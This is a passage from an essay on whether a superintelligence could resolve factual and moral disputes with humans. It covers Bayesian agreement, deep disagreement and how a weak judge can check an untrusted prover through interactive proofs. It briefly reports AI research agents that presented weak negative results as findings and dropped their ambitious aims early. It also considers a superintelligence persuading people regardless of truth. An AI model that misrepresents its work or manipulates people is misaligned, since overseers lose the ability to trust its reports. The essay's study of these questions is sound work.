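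Gödel saw that the same difficulty affects proofs. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, he asked how quickly a machine could find out whether a statement has a proof of a given length. He thought that if the time grew only in proportion to the length or its square, a machine could replace the mathematician's thinking about yes-or-no questions. His question is an early form of the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, but nobody has published an accepted proof.

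Some limits of this kind are theorems. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed for perfect play in a version of chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. Many others are conjectures, and a superintelligence might overturn them, as the AI models seem to have done with ETH. Even so, the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, which Aaronson (2026) gives as roughly exp(n/√log(n)), still grows faster than any fixed power of n. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* (2026) also points out that the refutation does not automatically provide faster algorithms for the practical problems that depended on the hypothesis.

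AI models may also be proving limits that were previously only suspected. The textbook method of multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^3 steps. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, others had reduced it to about 2.371 by 2024, and nobody had ruled out exponents arbitrarily close to 2. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI published a claimed proof that any method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. The argument is that a faster method could be used to compress circuits that check lists for repeated entries more than a lower bound for that task allows. The Lean version of the proof covers only methods that never divide. According to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the mathematician Zhi-Wei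 Sun claims that the best exponent is 2. If both claims concern the same kind of method, at least one is wrong. If OpenAI's is right, no superintelligence will be able to multiply large grids with an exponent below 9/4 in the model of computation that the proof covers.

These results describe the hardest cases, and the cases people care about are often much easier. Ryan Williams, quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*, says of the satisfiability problem in logic that "It's solved all the time in practice", even though nobody knows a fast method for its worst cases. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) observes more broadly that AI has brought most of the good consequences of P = NP while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. The codes are still secure because people designed them to be hard to break.

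Computational difficulty is probably the deciding factor in few ordinary disputes, though it matters more than undecidability does. If two planners disagree about whether a delivery schedule is the best possible, a superintelligence might find a better one, or it might fail to find one and still be unable to prove that none exists. But it can settle a dispute about whether the schedule gets every parcel there by Friday by checking the schedule.

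### Evidence that fits two theories

Missing data are a much more common obstacle. Suppose the only evidence in the dispute about the medicine is old records. Of the patients who took the drug, 80% were alive after five years, compared with 60% of those who did not. One theory is that the two groups were equally healthy to begin with and the drug saved lives. The other is that the drug does nothing, and doctors gave it to the healthier half of their patients, who would have done better anyway. If nobody recorded how healthy each patient was, both theories fit the records exactly. Their predictions differ only for a trial that assigned the drug by coin toss.

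| Theory | Records: took the drug | Records: did not | Trial: took the drug | Trial: did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug works | 80% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Doctors chose sturdier patients | 80% | 60% | 70% | 70% |

If two theories predict a piece of evidence equally well, then by Bayes' theorem that evidence doesn't change the odds between them. However long a superintelligence studies such evidence, it will therefore end with the odds it started with, unless it finds something else that bears on the question.

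The superintelligence will often find other evidence. It might notice that a fire at the factory stopped the supply for five months, so sturdy and frail patients alike went without the drug. Survival among the patients first treated in those months would distinguish between the theories, much as a trial would. Human economists and epidemiologists already look for such accidents, and a better reasoner would find more of them. It could also design the cheapest decisive trial, but it would still have to wait five years for the result.

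Sometimes the evidence needed to settle a question doesn't exist. If two people had a conversation forty years ago and both died without mentioning it, the evidence of what they said may be gone. And some interpretations of quantum mechanics agree about every measurement anyone could make. I suspect that a lack of evidence affects more ordinary factual disputes than any other limit does, because arguments about diet, economic policy, crime and history so often depend on what would have happened if something had been different. In most of these disputes, though, the data are missing only for now.

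### Conclusions that rest on a starting intuition

The parent at the lake faces a difficulty of another kind. Most people find each of these statements plausible:

1. Someone who can save either two people or one should save the two, unless there is a morally relevant difference between them.
2. Whose child someone is makes no such difference.
3. The parent may save their own child.

The three claims cannot all be true. Godwin would have kept the first two and given up the third, while most philosophers keep the third and give up the second. Both positions are consistent, and each side can argue validly from the two claims it keeps to the falsity of the one it rejects. A superintelligence would immediately see the conflict and the remote consequences of each way of resolving it, and some of those consequences might be bad enough to change our minds. But a consequence counts as bad only if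 it conflicts with some other intuition, so the reasoner still needs a starting point that it has not argued for.

Nearly every moral dispute depends on starting points, though often less than the participants think. People who argue about the death penalty might disagree about whether the state may ever kill and about whether executions deter murder. A superintelligence could make progress on deterrence while the disagreement about the state remained. Science needs starting points too. When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, and no experiment determines how much simplicity should count.

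### Whether philosophy is a special case

Nobody disputes that a superintelligence would be good at mathematics, but it is much less clear whether it would be equally good at moral philosophy. That depends partly on whether philosophy works like other subjects. Bentham's Bulldog gives "maybe 60% odds" that AIs able to answer important moral questions correctly are possible in principle, without calculating the figure or giving a date. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks that AIs that miss the right answers would probably still come closer to them than humans do.

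The essay offers three reasons for optimism. First, philosophy is mostly a priori, so an AI could make progress quickly by thinking, without waiting for experiments. Second, humans already know things that nobody can verify directly, even though evolution selected them for reproduction and gave them philosophical ability only as a by-product. Developers who aim at that ability on purpose should get more of it. Third, a world with superintelligence would have an enormous amount of thinking available for designing better methods.

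Bentham's Bulldog admits that the first reason bears only on speed, and that the third may be circular, because designing a reliable method for unverifiable questions might require already being able to answer them. So the case depends mainly on the comparison with humans. One of its examples is our knowledge that stars still exist after they leave the observable universe. A commenter on Forethought's site objected that we know this from physics, which rests on a great deal of observation, and that we could not have learned it by thinking alone. The commenter is right about the stars, but another example, that average utilitarianism is false, is harder to explain by observation.

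Average utilitarianism says that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare. It implies that if everyone alive is in agony, adding people whose agony is slightly milder makes the world better. Philosophers reject the theory largely on the intuition that this is absurd. An AI trained on human writing would probably share that intuition, as Bentham's Bulldog expects. But it would probably also pick up our partiality towards our own children. Because humans have both intuitions, comparing itself with humans would not tell the AI which one to trust. The essay concedes something close to this when it says that reflection may only make beliefs more coherent, so a reasoner who starts from the wrong beliefs would still be wrong.

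Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and decision theory, is more pessimistic because we understand how science makes progress far better than how philosophy does. Mathematicians can state their axioms and rules of proof. Science has at least an idealised model, Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable explanation of the data and gives more weight to those that shorter programs can express. Philosophy has nothing comparable, and its methods look different on the surface, so it would be surprising if whatever makes an AI good at science made it equally good at philosophy.

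Metaphilosophy studies what philosophy is and how it makes progress, and is itself a branch of philosophy. Wei Dai concluded from this, in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019) and the discussion beneath it, that if humans have made little progress in metaphilosophy by the time AI reaches human level, AI probably won't help much with it either. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that he saw no argument for this. He suggested that the gap between technology and philosophy might even shrink, since humans are only just capable of philosophy and there may be more room to improve, but he called his intuitions on this extremely fragile and probably wrong.

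The philosopher Timothy Williamson rejects the idea that philosophy is exceptional. He regards it as a science, though, like mathematics, not a natural one. It advances through small contributions from thousands of people, and it differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. On this view, a mind that is superb at several sciences should be good at philosophy too. But calling philosophy a science does not give it the feedback that other sciences have. A false theorem will sooner or later cause an AI to fail at a proof or build a bridge that falls down, but the AI may never encounter anything that corrects a false moral theory.

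History offers some support to both sides. AI Impacts' essay *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, which argues that human-level and superhuman AIs would be philosophical, mentions a definition of philosophy as "the study of confusing questions". If that is right, philosophy is hard almost by definition, because once people find a good method for a question they stop calling it philosophical. But people do find such methods. For centuries scholars disagreed about how two gamblers should divide the stakes if they had to abandon a game. This looked like a matter of opinion about fairness, but the answer turned out to depend mostly on a calculation. Suppose the first to win three rounds takes everything, and one player leads by two rounds to one. In 1494 Luca Pacioli proposed dividing the money in proportion to the rounds already won, which gives the leader two thirds. Blaise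 Pascal and Pierre de Fermat saw in 1654 that the division should depend on each player's chance of winning from there. The leader wins the next round half the time, and otherwise the players are level, so the leader should get three quarters.

A superintelligence might settle some moral questions the way Pascal and Fermat settled how to divide the stakes of an unfinished game. Wei Dai's argument gives us no reason to think it would fail, but it does show that success in mathematics is weak evidence of success in ethics. So 60% seems a little high as the probability that a superintelligence would find the right answers, though not as the probability that it would do better than humans.

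### What current systems can do

Today's AI models are not superintelligent, but their ability already varies widely with the task. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In the $300-a-problem run on open Erdős problems, Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%). It disproved one conjecture with a counterexample in 15 hours for $218, and proved another in 16 hours for $247. Its other 66 attempts ran out of budget without a verified proof.

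Epoch AI's further attempts, with larger budgets, raised the number of problems solved to five and the cost of all attempts to over $220,000. By October 29, people and AI systems elsewhere had raised the number solved to 17, many of them through OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs, according to the list that accompanies Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. The 3% score therefore understates what AI could do with these problems even two months later. All these figures measure how often a model finds a proof. Lean rejects every faulty proof, so the model never has to judge whether its own argument is correct.

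AI ability varies between fields, even those where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *AI in math* (2026) reports that Astra set a record on its index of mathematical ability but remained behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

Judging what matters seems to be a separate skill from proving things. In December, Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) reported that outside researchers had found a second result in OpenAI's paper on multiplying grids of numbers. The result is that a circuit that checks a list for repeats needs a number of steps that grows faster than the list. Williams said that researchers had regarded this type of problem as essentially a black hole since the early 1970s. Tel Aviv University's Or Zamir thinks the result may matter more than the one in the paper's title. OpenAI had apparently not noticed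 it, and the abstract mentions it only to support the claim about grids.

The best evidence about judgement comes from research that can't be graded automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use for each question, further credit for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote each paper, and had spent months on the same question, then reviewed what the agents wrote.

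The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed ideas much like the authors' own but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets, and presented these weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half of their model budget. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions.

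Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Developers have also released stronger models since. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors later made and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and carrying on. These rejections suggest that the AI reviewers could tell that the arguments were bad, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts, and nobody tested the AI reviewers on a good paper.

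## Disputes between parties with different starting points

If a superintelligence has found the right answer to a disputed question, its ability to convince us by argument depends on what it already shares with us. Economists and computer scientists have worked out what happens when two parties share almost everything except their evidence, while philosophers have mostly argued about parties who share much less.

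### Why honest Bayesians end up agreeing

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a probability for every possibility, called a prior, and revises it by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in, which gives a posterior. Two reasoners have a common prior if they held the same probabilities before either saw any evidence. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have a common prior and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people who trust each other can make their posteriors common knowledge by stating them aloud.

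The proof is short. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior for an event is 70%. The possibilities that common knowledge leaves open divide into the different bodies of evidence Alice might have, each of which would put her at 70%. The average of these posteriors is also 70%, so that is the event's probability given only what is common knowledge. By the same reasoning, Bob's posterior equals the event's probability given only what is common knowledge. Since Alice and Bob have a common prior, this probability is the same for both, so their posteriors must match.

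In Aumann's example, Alice and Bob begin by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. Each tosses it in private and then states the probability that the next toss will land heads. Aumann observes that if neither knows how many tosses the other made, they will keep revising their probabilities until they agree. To add numbers to his example, suppose each made either one toss or four, with equal chance, and both know these odds. Alice made four tosses and saw three heads, while Bob made four and saw one. Under this prior, the probability of heads on the next toss is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), so Alice states 67% and Bob states 33%.

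1. They announce 67% and 33%. Bob can't tell whether Alice saw one head in one toss or three heads in four, so he weighs both and moves up to 45%. Alice moves down to 55%.
2. They announce these figures. If Bob had seen only a single tail, he would have moved to 52%, so his 45% tells Alice that he had four tosses. Her 55% tells him the same about her.
3. Both can now work out that there were four heads in eight tosses, and both say 50%.

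Another of Aumann's cases, restated here with cards, shows that two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Somebody draws one of four cards numbered 1 to 4, and Alice and Bob each estimate the probability that it is a 1 or a 4. The card is a 1. Alice knows only that it is a 1 or a 2, so her probability is 50%. Bob knows only that it isn't a 4, so his is 33%. Alice can work out Bob's figure, and Bob can work out hers, because it would also be 50% if she knew only that the card was a 3 or a 4. If Bob now says "33%" aloud, Alice learns nothing new and stays at 50%. If she had been choosing between a 3 and a 4, she would have learned from this that the card was a 3 and dropped to zero. Since she stays at 50%, Bob rules out the 3 and also moves to 50%.

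People can also agree without learning each other's evidence. If Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private and then estimate the probability that the coins match, both will say 50% whatever they saw, even though either could give the other the answer by revealing their own result. Agreement of this kind doesn't settle the dispute. And if Bob moves to 99% only because a trusted superintelligence announces 99%, he has deferred to it without learning why the claim is true.

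### How long the conversation takes

Economists already knew that such exchanges end eventually if the number of possibilities is finite. Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that they need not take absurdly long. Aaronson had suspected that they might, which would have explained why real people go on disagreeing. In one version of his procedure, two parties with a common prior come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 2/(δε²) messages. For example, they need at most 2,000 messages to have at least a 90% chance of coming within ten percentage points, however much either of them knows. As long as they differ by that much that often, an onlooker keeps learning something new from their messages about the quantity in dispute, and the amount anyone can learn about a number between 0 and 1 is limited.

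A superintelligence could therefore know a billion times as much as we do without making the conversation any longer. The computation is much harder, because to choose a message, each party has to average over everything the other might know, given all that both have said so far. Aaronson designed a procedure that lets limited reasoners imitate this so closely that nobody could tell the difference from the transcript. Its running time does not depend on how much they know, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), and 1/(δ³ε⁶) is a billion for the accuracy in the example. Aaronson calls the procedure "still not practical", and a superintelligence could not run it either.

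The procedure also requires each party to sample what the other might know. Aaronson concedes that this assumption is debatable, but replies that we do something similar whenever we try to guess what somebody is thinking. That is a fair reply for two people, but a human talking to a superintelligence would have to imagine things it might have noticed that no human ever has, and sample them in the right proportions.

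Actual conversations don't go the way they would between Bayesians with a common prior. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks the chance is 90%. If they were such Bayesians, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, but most people would be pleased if a friend moved to 15%.

### When the priors differ

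Aumann saw that people who respect each other often disagree strongly, and thought this might count against the common prior. But he suggested another explanation, that each suspects the other of systematic errors. The economist Robin Hanson developed a related idea in *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003). His "wannabes" would like to be Bayesians with a common prior but lack the computing power. If they agree that their estimates pass certain easy consistency checks, they can knowingly disagree about a question only if they also knowingly disagree about an average error, which does not depend on the state of the world. So if a doctor and a superintelligence have heard each other's estimates and still differ about a drug, they may be disagreeing more about how often each of them is wrong than about the drug.

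Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, examines where differing priors come from. Two astronomers have the same data, but one believes the universe is infinite and the other believes it is finite, and they attribute the disagreement to their priors. If one of them thinks the priors could just as easily have been swapped, whatever the size of the universe, he has no grounds for preferring his own. To keep it, he must believe that his prior would have been different if the universe had been a different size, and that his colleague's prior doesn't depend on the size in this way. Genes can't explain this difference, because inheritance works the same way for both astronomers and is unrelated to cosmology. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same prior.

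A human and a superintelligence have different origins, so Hanson's argument does not by itself show that they should have the same prior. It does suggest that each should ask whether the way it got its prior makes that prior reliable. If developers trained the superintelligence on millions of proofs that a program had checked, its hunches about proofs should be reliable, probably more so than ours. It is harder for either side to defend its moral intuitions this way, since ours come partly from evolution and the superintelligence's would come largely from human writing.

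Aaronson rejects the common prior as "fundamentally misguided". He holds that our priors, though not all rational, are part of what makes us who we are, and that calculating what you would believe with somebody else's prior is very different from believing it. This is true of people, but it doesn't answer Hanson, who wants to know what entitles them to their confidence. Hanson's argument is also incomplete, because he says the astronomers should have the same prior but doesn't say which one.

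*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) describes a method for a human and an AI that start with different priors. They exchange messages until some common prior would fit their remaining beliefs, then follow Aaronson's method. For one question, this takes at most about D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states of the task. Fifty yes-or-no facts are enough to make D about 10^15. This figure is only an upper limit on how long Nayebi's method can take, though he treats it as a basic obstacle to agreement between humans and AI. The minimum he proves for two parties and one question grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so a much faster method may exist.

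*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), by Natalie Collina, Aaron Roth and their co-authors, requires only that both parties be calibrated. For example, the things a party calls 70% likely must happen about 70% of the time. Each party must also remain calibrated when the cases are sorted by what the other party has just said. According to *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (2026), parties that meet these conditions can exchange predictions efficiently without knowing a common prior or sharing their raw data.

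Agreement also depends on what the parties tell each other. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that parties who share only which action they think best may need arbitrarily many bits to agree, even on problems that a short exchange could solve. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) give an example with three pieces of evidence in which ideal reasoners who only name actions choose the worse action a quarter of the time. They then had pairs of AI agents solve mazes that each agent could see only in part. Language models that stated probabilities often did no better than models that only named a move, until the researchers corrected the probabilities.

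These experiments paired AIs with each other, so they don't show how a human would fare. The researchers also learned their correction from cases with known answers, so it could help only in disputes where such cases exist. A doctor and an AI could collect them from thousands of patients, but nobody can check past verdicts about which child a parent should save.

### When the rules are in dispute

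All these results assume that both parties already reason by acceptable rules. Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, showed in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) that an argument cannot supply such rules to somebody who lacks them. Achilles gives the Tortoise two premises and a conclusion:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
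- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but doesn't see why he must accept the conclusion, Z. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it and still does not accept Z. Achilles then needs him to grant D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and so on without end.

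In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", Achilles mistakenly treats a rule of inference as one more thing to believe. A written statement of the rule is useless to someone who won't apply it. A proof assistant such as Lean can draw conclusions because its programmers built the rules into the program. Similarly, a superintelligence can argue only with people who already make at least some of the inferences it relies on.

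Few people refuse to draw a conclusion from premises they accept, as Lewis Carroll's Tortoise does, but mathematicians do sometimes disagree about rules of logic. Intuitionists, who follow the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, refuse to assume that every statement is either true or false, so they reject some proofs that most mathematicians accept. Both camps can still agree that a theorem follows if the disputed rule is allowed, because they can see which steps use it. People who argue about medicine or morality seldom state their rules so exactly, and may not notice that they are using different ones.

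### Deep disagreement

In a deep disagreement, the parties also differ on what counts as a good reason. The philosopher Robert Fogelin argued in 1985 that argument cannot resolve such disputes, because it works only between people who share a background of beliefs, values and ways of resolving questions. One of his examples was abortion, where people can agree on all the biology and still disagree about whether a foetus is a person. He quoted Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that "At the end of reasons comes persuasion", which Wittgenstein illustrated with missionaries converting natives. It would be alarming to end a dispute with a superintelligence this way, because a superintelligence could presumably convert us whether or not it was right.

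Richard Feldman replied in 2005 that Fogelin had overlooked a possible outcome. If neither side can give good reasons for its starting point, both should suspend judgement, and an argument can show them this. The dispute then has a rational resolution even though neither side has won. This is a good correction to Fogelin, but it offers less than we want from a superintelligence. Two parties who suspend judgement have not found out who was right, and a parent at the lake still has to choose whom to swim towards. They also have to agree that their reasons are evenly balanced, which someone who regards his sense of duty to his own child as strong evidence will deny.

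The philosophers Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse are more hopeful. In *Deep Disagreements*, they point out that people who share nothing can't disagree at all. If one person says that birds fly and another denies it, but they mean different things by "bird" and "fly", they have only talked past each other. Aikin and Talisse conclude that the parties to any real disagreement share enough to resolve it in principle. They add that arguing can create common ground over time, and that people who give up on argument may mistake a difficult dispute for one that can't be resolved.

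The warning about giving up too soon is sensible, but two parties can share enough to disagree about something without sharing enough to settle it. In the parent's case, the two sides mean the same things by "child", "drown" and "may" and agree about everything happening in the lake, but they still disagree about what the parent should do.

Aikin and Talisse are more persuasive about one way of dismissing opponents. Writers in the neo-reactionary political movement hold that universities and the press have brainwashed nearly everyone, and when their arguments fail to convince, they take this as evidence of how brainwashed the audience is. Aikin and Talisse answer that if an illusion is that hard to detect, the people who claim to have escaped it can't be sure they have. We could give a similar answer if a superintelligence blamed our resistance on biases we inherited from evolution. It may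 be right, but its training could also have given it biases it can't detect, so it would need independent evidence that the bias is ours.

Even people who have a lot in common can take years over a disagreement about basic assumptions. *Karate Kid and Realistic Expectations for Disagreement Resolution*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, mentions a long debate between Hanson and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether AI would advance in one sudden leap, which they never really resolved. The post suggests that people may need to see a pattern for themselves a few times before they really believe in it, and that hearing an idea explained badly the first few times can put them off it. A commenter instead blamed poor procedure, saying that people often avoid conflict and don't tie their beliefs to predictions. A patient superintelligence could fix the procedure and find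 better explanations, but we would still have to absorb the ideas ourselves.

### Minds that no argument would move

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments* claims that for any argument, however convincing, some possible mind rejects it. One reason is the number of possible minds. About two to the power of a trillion minds can be written in a trillion bits or fewer, and a claim about all of them is false if it fails for even one. The other reason is that minds are physical systems. If a machine accepts an argument by raising a voltage, an engineer could build a nearly identical machine that lowers it instead. Yudkowsky treats compulsion as a property of the minds that process arguments, not of the arguments themselves.

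He applies this to learning from experience as well as to morality. Someone who draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel might reasonably put the chance of red on the next draw at 5/7. Another mind that started from a more unusual prior could apply Bayes' theorem just as correctly and get 2/7.

Yudkowsky is right that no argument would convince every possible mind, but this doesn't tell us much about any mind we are likely to argue with. The same reasoning applies to proofs in arithmetic, yet mathematicians settle questions by proof all the time. He allows that some arguments might convince every neurologically intact human. The practical question is whether a superintelligence trained on human writing would be similar enough to us that each side could convince the other by argument.

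A superintelligence trained on human writing would probably share our starting points in subjects where mistakes have consequences. A model that expected fewer red balls after seeing many red ones would do badly at almost everything developers train it to do, and the training would correct it. It would also struggle to learn mathematics without learning our rules of proof. Training doesn't correct moral starting points in this way, and human writing contains many that conflict. A superintelligence that learned from this writing would know every human moral position, but it need not hold the one most of us do. It might also predict perfectly which arguments would persuade us without being persuaded by them.

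A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that developers could teach an AI what humans think about right and wrong and let it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code the AI would run to make that judgement, and where the code would come from. The reader answered that if we already knew, the AI wouldn't be smarter than us. That is a fair point, since we can benefit from a good judge without understanding the judge's brain. But we need some reason to think the judge is good, and the reader didn't give one.

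### How much common ground each dispute offers

The dispute over the proof starts with the most common ground. Anyone who can read the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis already accepts its definitions, its axioms and nearly all its rules of inference. Williams doubted the hypothesis for years and Paturi believed it, so they may disagree about how likely the proof is to contain a mistake, but they agree on what would count as one. If every step is valid, the hypothesis is false, however confident anyone was in it beforehand.

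In the dispute about the medicine, the parties share their methods but may start with very different probabilities. Suppose we give the drug a 90% chance of working and the superintelligence gives it 10%. The old records fit both theories equally well, so they change neither figure. A trial then assigns the drug by coin toss, with 100 patients in each group, and 70 in each group survive. If the drug works, we would expect about 80 survivors with it and 60 without it. The result is about 145 times as probable if the drug does nothing as it is if the drug works. Our 90% falls to about 6%, and the superintelligence's 10% falls to less than 0.1%. With twice as many patients and the same survival rates, both figures fall below 0.1%. The parties can therefore reach agreement without a common prior if they have enough data and agree on what each theory predicts. The trial would not persuade someone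 who thinks a doctor's experience outweighs any trial, and the disagreement with that person is deep.

In the parent's case, the two sides share the facts, the logic and most of their moral beliefs, but no trial can settle their remaining disagreement. Argument can still narrow it. The superintelligence might ask whether the parent may save their own child instead of ten others, or a thousand, or a million. Most people will say no at some point, and so accept that numbers can outweigh a parent's special duty. The two sides then disagree about how many strangers' children it takes. The superintelligence thinks two are enough, most of us think it takes many more, and neither side can find the number by a method the other must accept.

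## Arguments that a weaker reasoner can check

Unlike the dispute about the parent at the lake, many questions can be settled by a method that both sides must accept, and testing a proposed answer is often far easier than finding one. When it is, a weak reasoner can confirm a superintelligence's answer without trusting the superintelligence.

### Finding and checking

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne listed 2^67 − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, among the numbers he believed to be prime. Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that it is not prime, but his method did not reveal any factors. At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903, Frank Nelson Cole multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on the blackboard and got Mersenne's number. According to a later account by the mathematician E. T. Bell, Cole did not say a word, and finding the factors had taken him three years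 of Sundays.

Anyone in the room could have checked Cole's multiplication in well under an hour, without knowing how he had found the factors or whether he was honest. Finding the smaller factor by trying each prime in turn would take more than ten million divisions. The gap grows with larger numbers. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on one processor core, but a laptop can multiply the two factors in a tiny fraction of a second.

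Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no questions where every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in reasonable time. Here "reasonable" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If the question is whether a number has a factor other than 1 and itself, the certificate is such a factor. If the question is whether a formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to "true" or "false", the certificate is a list of settings that does so. If the question is whether a theorem has a proof of a given length, the certificate is the proof.

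The definition covers only "yes" answers. If no choice of "true" and "false" satisfies a formula with 300 variables, the superintelligence can't show us anything as simple as a satisfying choice, and most computer scientists believe that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificate. The superintelligence may still be able to convince us if we can ask it questions.

### The colour-blind judge

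Suppose a superintelligence tells a colour-blind judge that two balls, which look identical to him, are different colours. The judge can test this as follows:

1. He holds up one ball in each hand and lets the superintelligence look at them.
2. He turns away, tosses a coin where the superintelligence can't see it, and swaps the balls if the coin lands heads.
3. He holds them up again and asks whether he swapped them.
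4. He repeats this as often as he likes.

The superintelligence will answer correctly every time if the colours differ. If the balls are identical, it sees the same thing whether or not the judge swapped them, so it can only guess, however intelligent it is. The probability of guessing correctly k times in a row is 1/2^k, about one in a thousand for ten rounds and one in a million for twenty. If the judge initially thought there was a 50% chance that the superintelligence was guessing, then after ten correct answers he should lower that to 1 in 1,025.

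The judge now has strong evidence that the balls differ, although he still can't see the difference and doesn't know which ball is red. He also doesn't know that they differ in colour, because the superintelligence could have told them apart by a scratch on one of them. He can't convince a friend by playing a recording, because he and the superintelligence could have agreed on the answers beforehand. In a public dispute, each sceptic would have to toss the coins or trust the person who did.

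Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson used the same idea in the 1980s for a kind of mathematical claim that nobody knows how to prove briefly in every case. The claim concerns two networks, each a set of numbered points with lines between some of them. The prover, the computer scientists' term for the party trying to convince the judge, claims that no renumbering of the points would turn one network into the other. The judge secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its numbers and asks the prover which one it was. A sufficiently powerful prover can always tell if the claim is true. If it is false, the shuffled network could equally well have come from either, so the prover has to guess.

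### What an untrusted prover can show

The prover can't reliably fool the judge in these games because he can't predict the judge's random choices. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved how wide a range of claims a judge can check this way. The central trick is to turn a logical formula into arithmetic, and a small example shows how this helps the judge catch a lie.

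If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression x + y − xy equals 1 when the formula "x or y" is true and 0 when it is false. Its sum over all four combinations of x and y is therefore the number of combinations that make the formula true, which is three. Suppose the prover claims there are four.

1. The judge asks the prover to add up the two cases y = 0 and y = 1 while leaving x unknown. The honest answer is x + 1, whose values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. The prover needs a total of 4, so it answers with something else, say the constant 2.
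2. The judge picks a random value for x between 0 and 999, say 5. The prover is now committed to a value of 2, whereas the true value is 6.
3. The judge asks for the expression with x = 5 and y unknown. The honest answer is 5 − 4y, whose values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 6. The prover needs 2, so it answers 3 − 4y.
4. The judge picks a random value for y, say 7. The prover's expression gives −25. The judge puts x = 5 and y = 7 into the original expression himself, gets −23, and knows that the prover lied.

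Two different straight lines cross at most once, so each random choice gives a lying prover at most one chance in a thousand of escaping detection. Longer formulas lead to curves instead of lines, and the judge must choose from a larger range of numbers, but the method is the same. With 300 variables the judge needs 300 rounds, while a direct count would take about 10^90 steps. If the true count is zero, the prover can convince the judge that nothing satisfies the formula, which a list of examples could not show.

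Shamir's theorem, written IP = PSPACE, covers far more than counting. IP is the set of questions that a judge with limited time and a supply of random numbers can settle by questioning an unlimited prover he doesn't trust. PSPACE is the set that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Shamir proved that the two sets are the same. They include the question of who wins from a given position in chess on a board of any size, provided the rules end every game within a reasonable number of moves. So the beginner who couldn't tell whether White's retreat was a blunder could in principle find out by questioning a strong enough player, with a laptop to do the arithmetic, even if that player wanted to deceive him.

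However, the theorem puts no limit on how much work the prover does. In the example, the prover had to add up the cases, and with 300 variables no physical computer could do that by brute force. The theorem shows that a weak and suspicious judge can check the prover's claims, but a real superintelligence may still be unable to do the prover's work.

The judge and the prover must also begin with an exactly stated question. "Does this drug prolong life?" does not become a formula until somebody has decided which patients, what dose and how many years, and even then the answer depends on facts about human bodies that no calculation from the question will supply. (Debate, the subject of a later section, extends interactive proof by adding a second prover, and it faces the same difficulty.)

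### What a proof assistant checks

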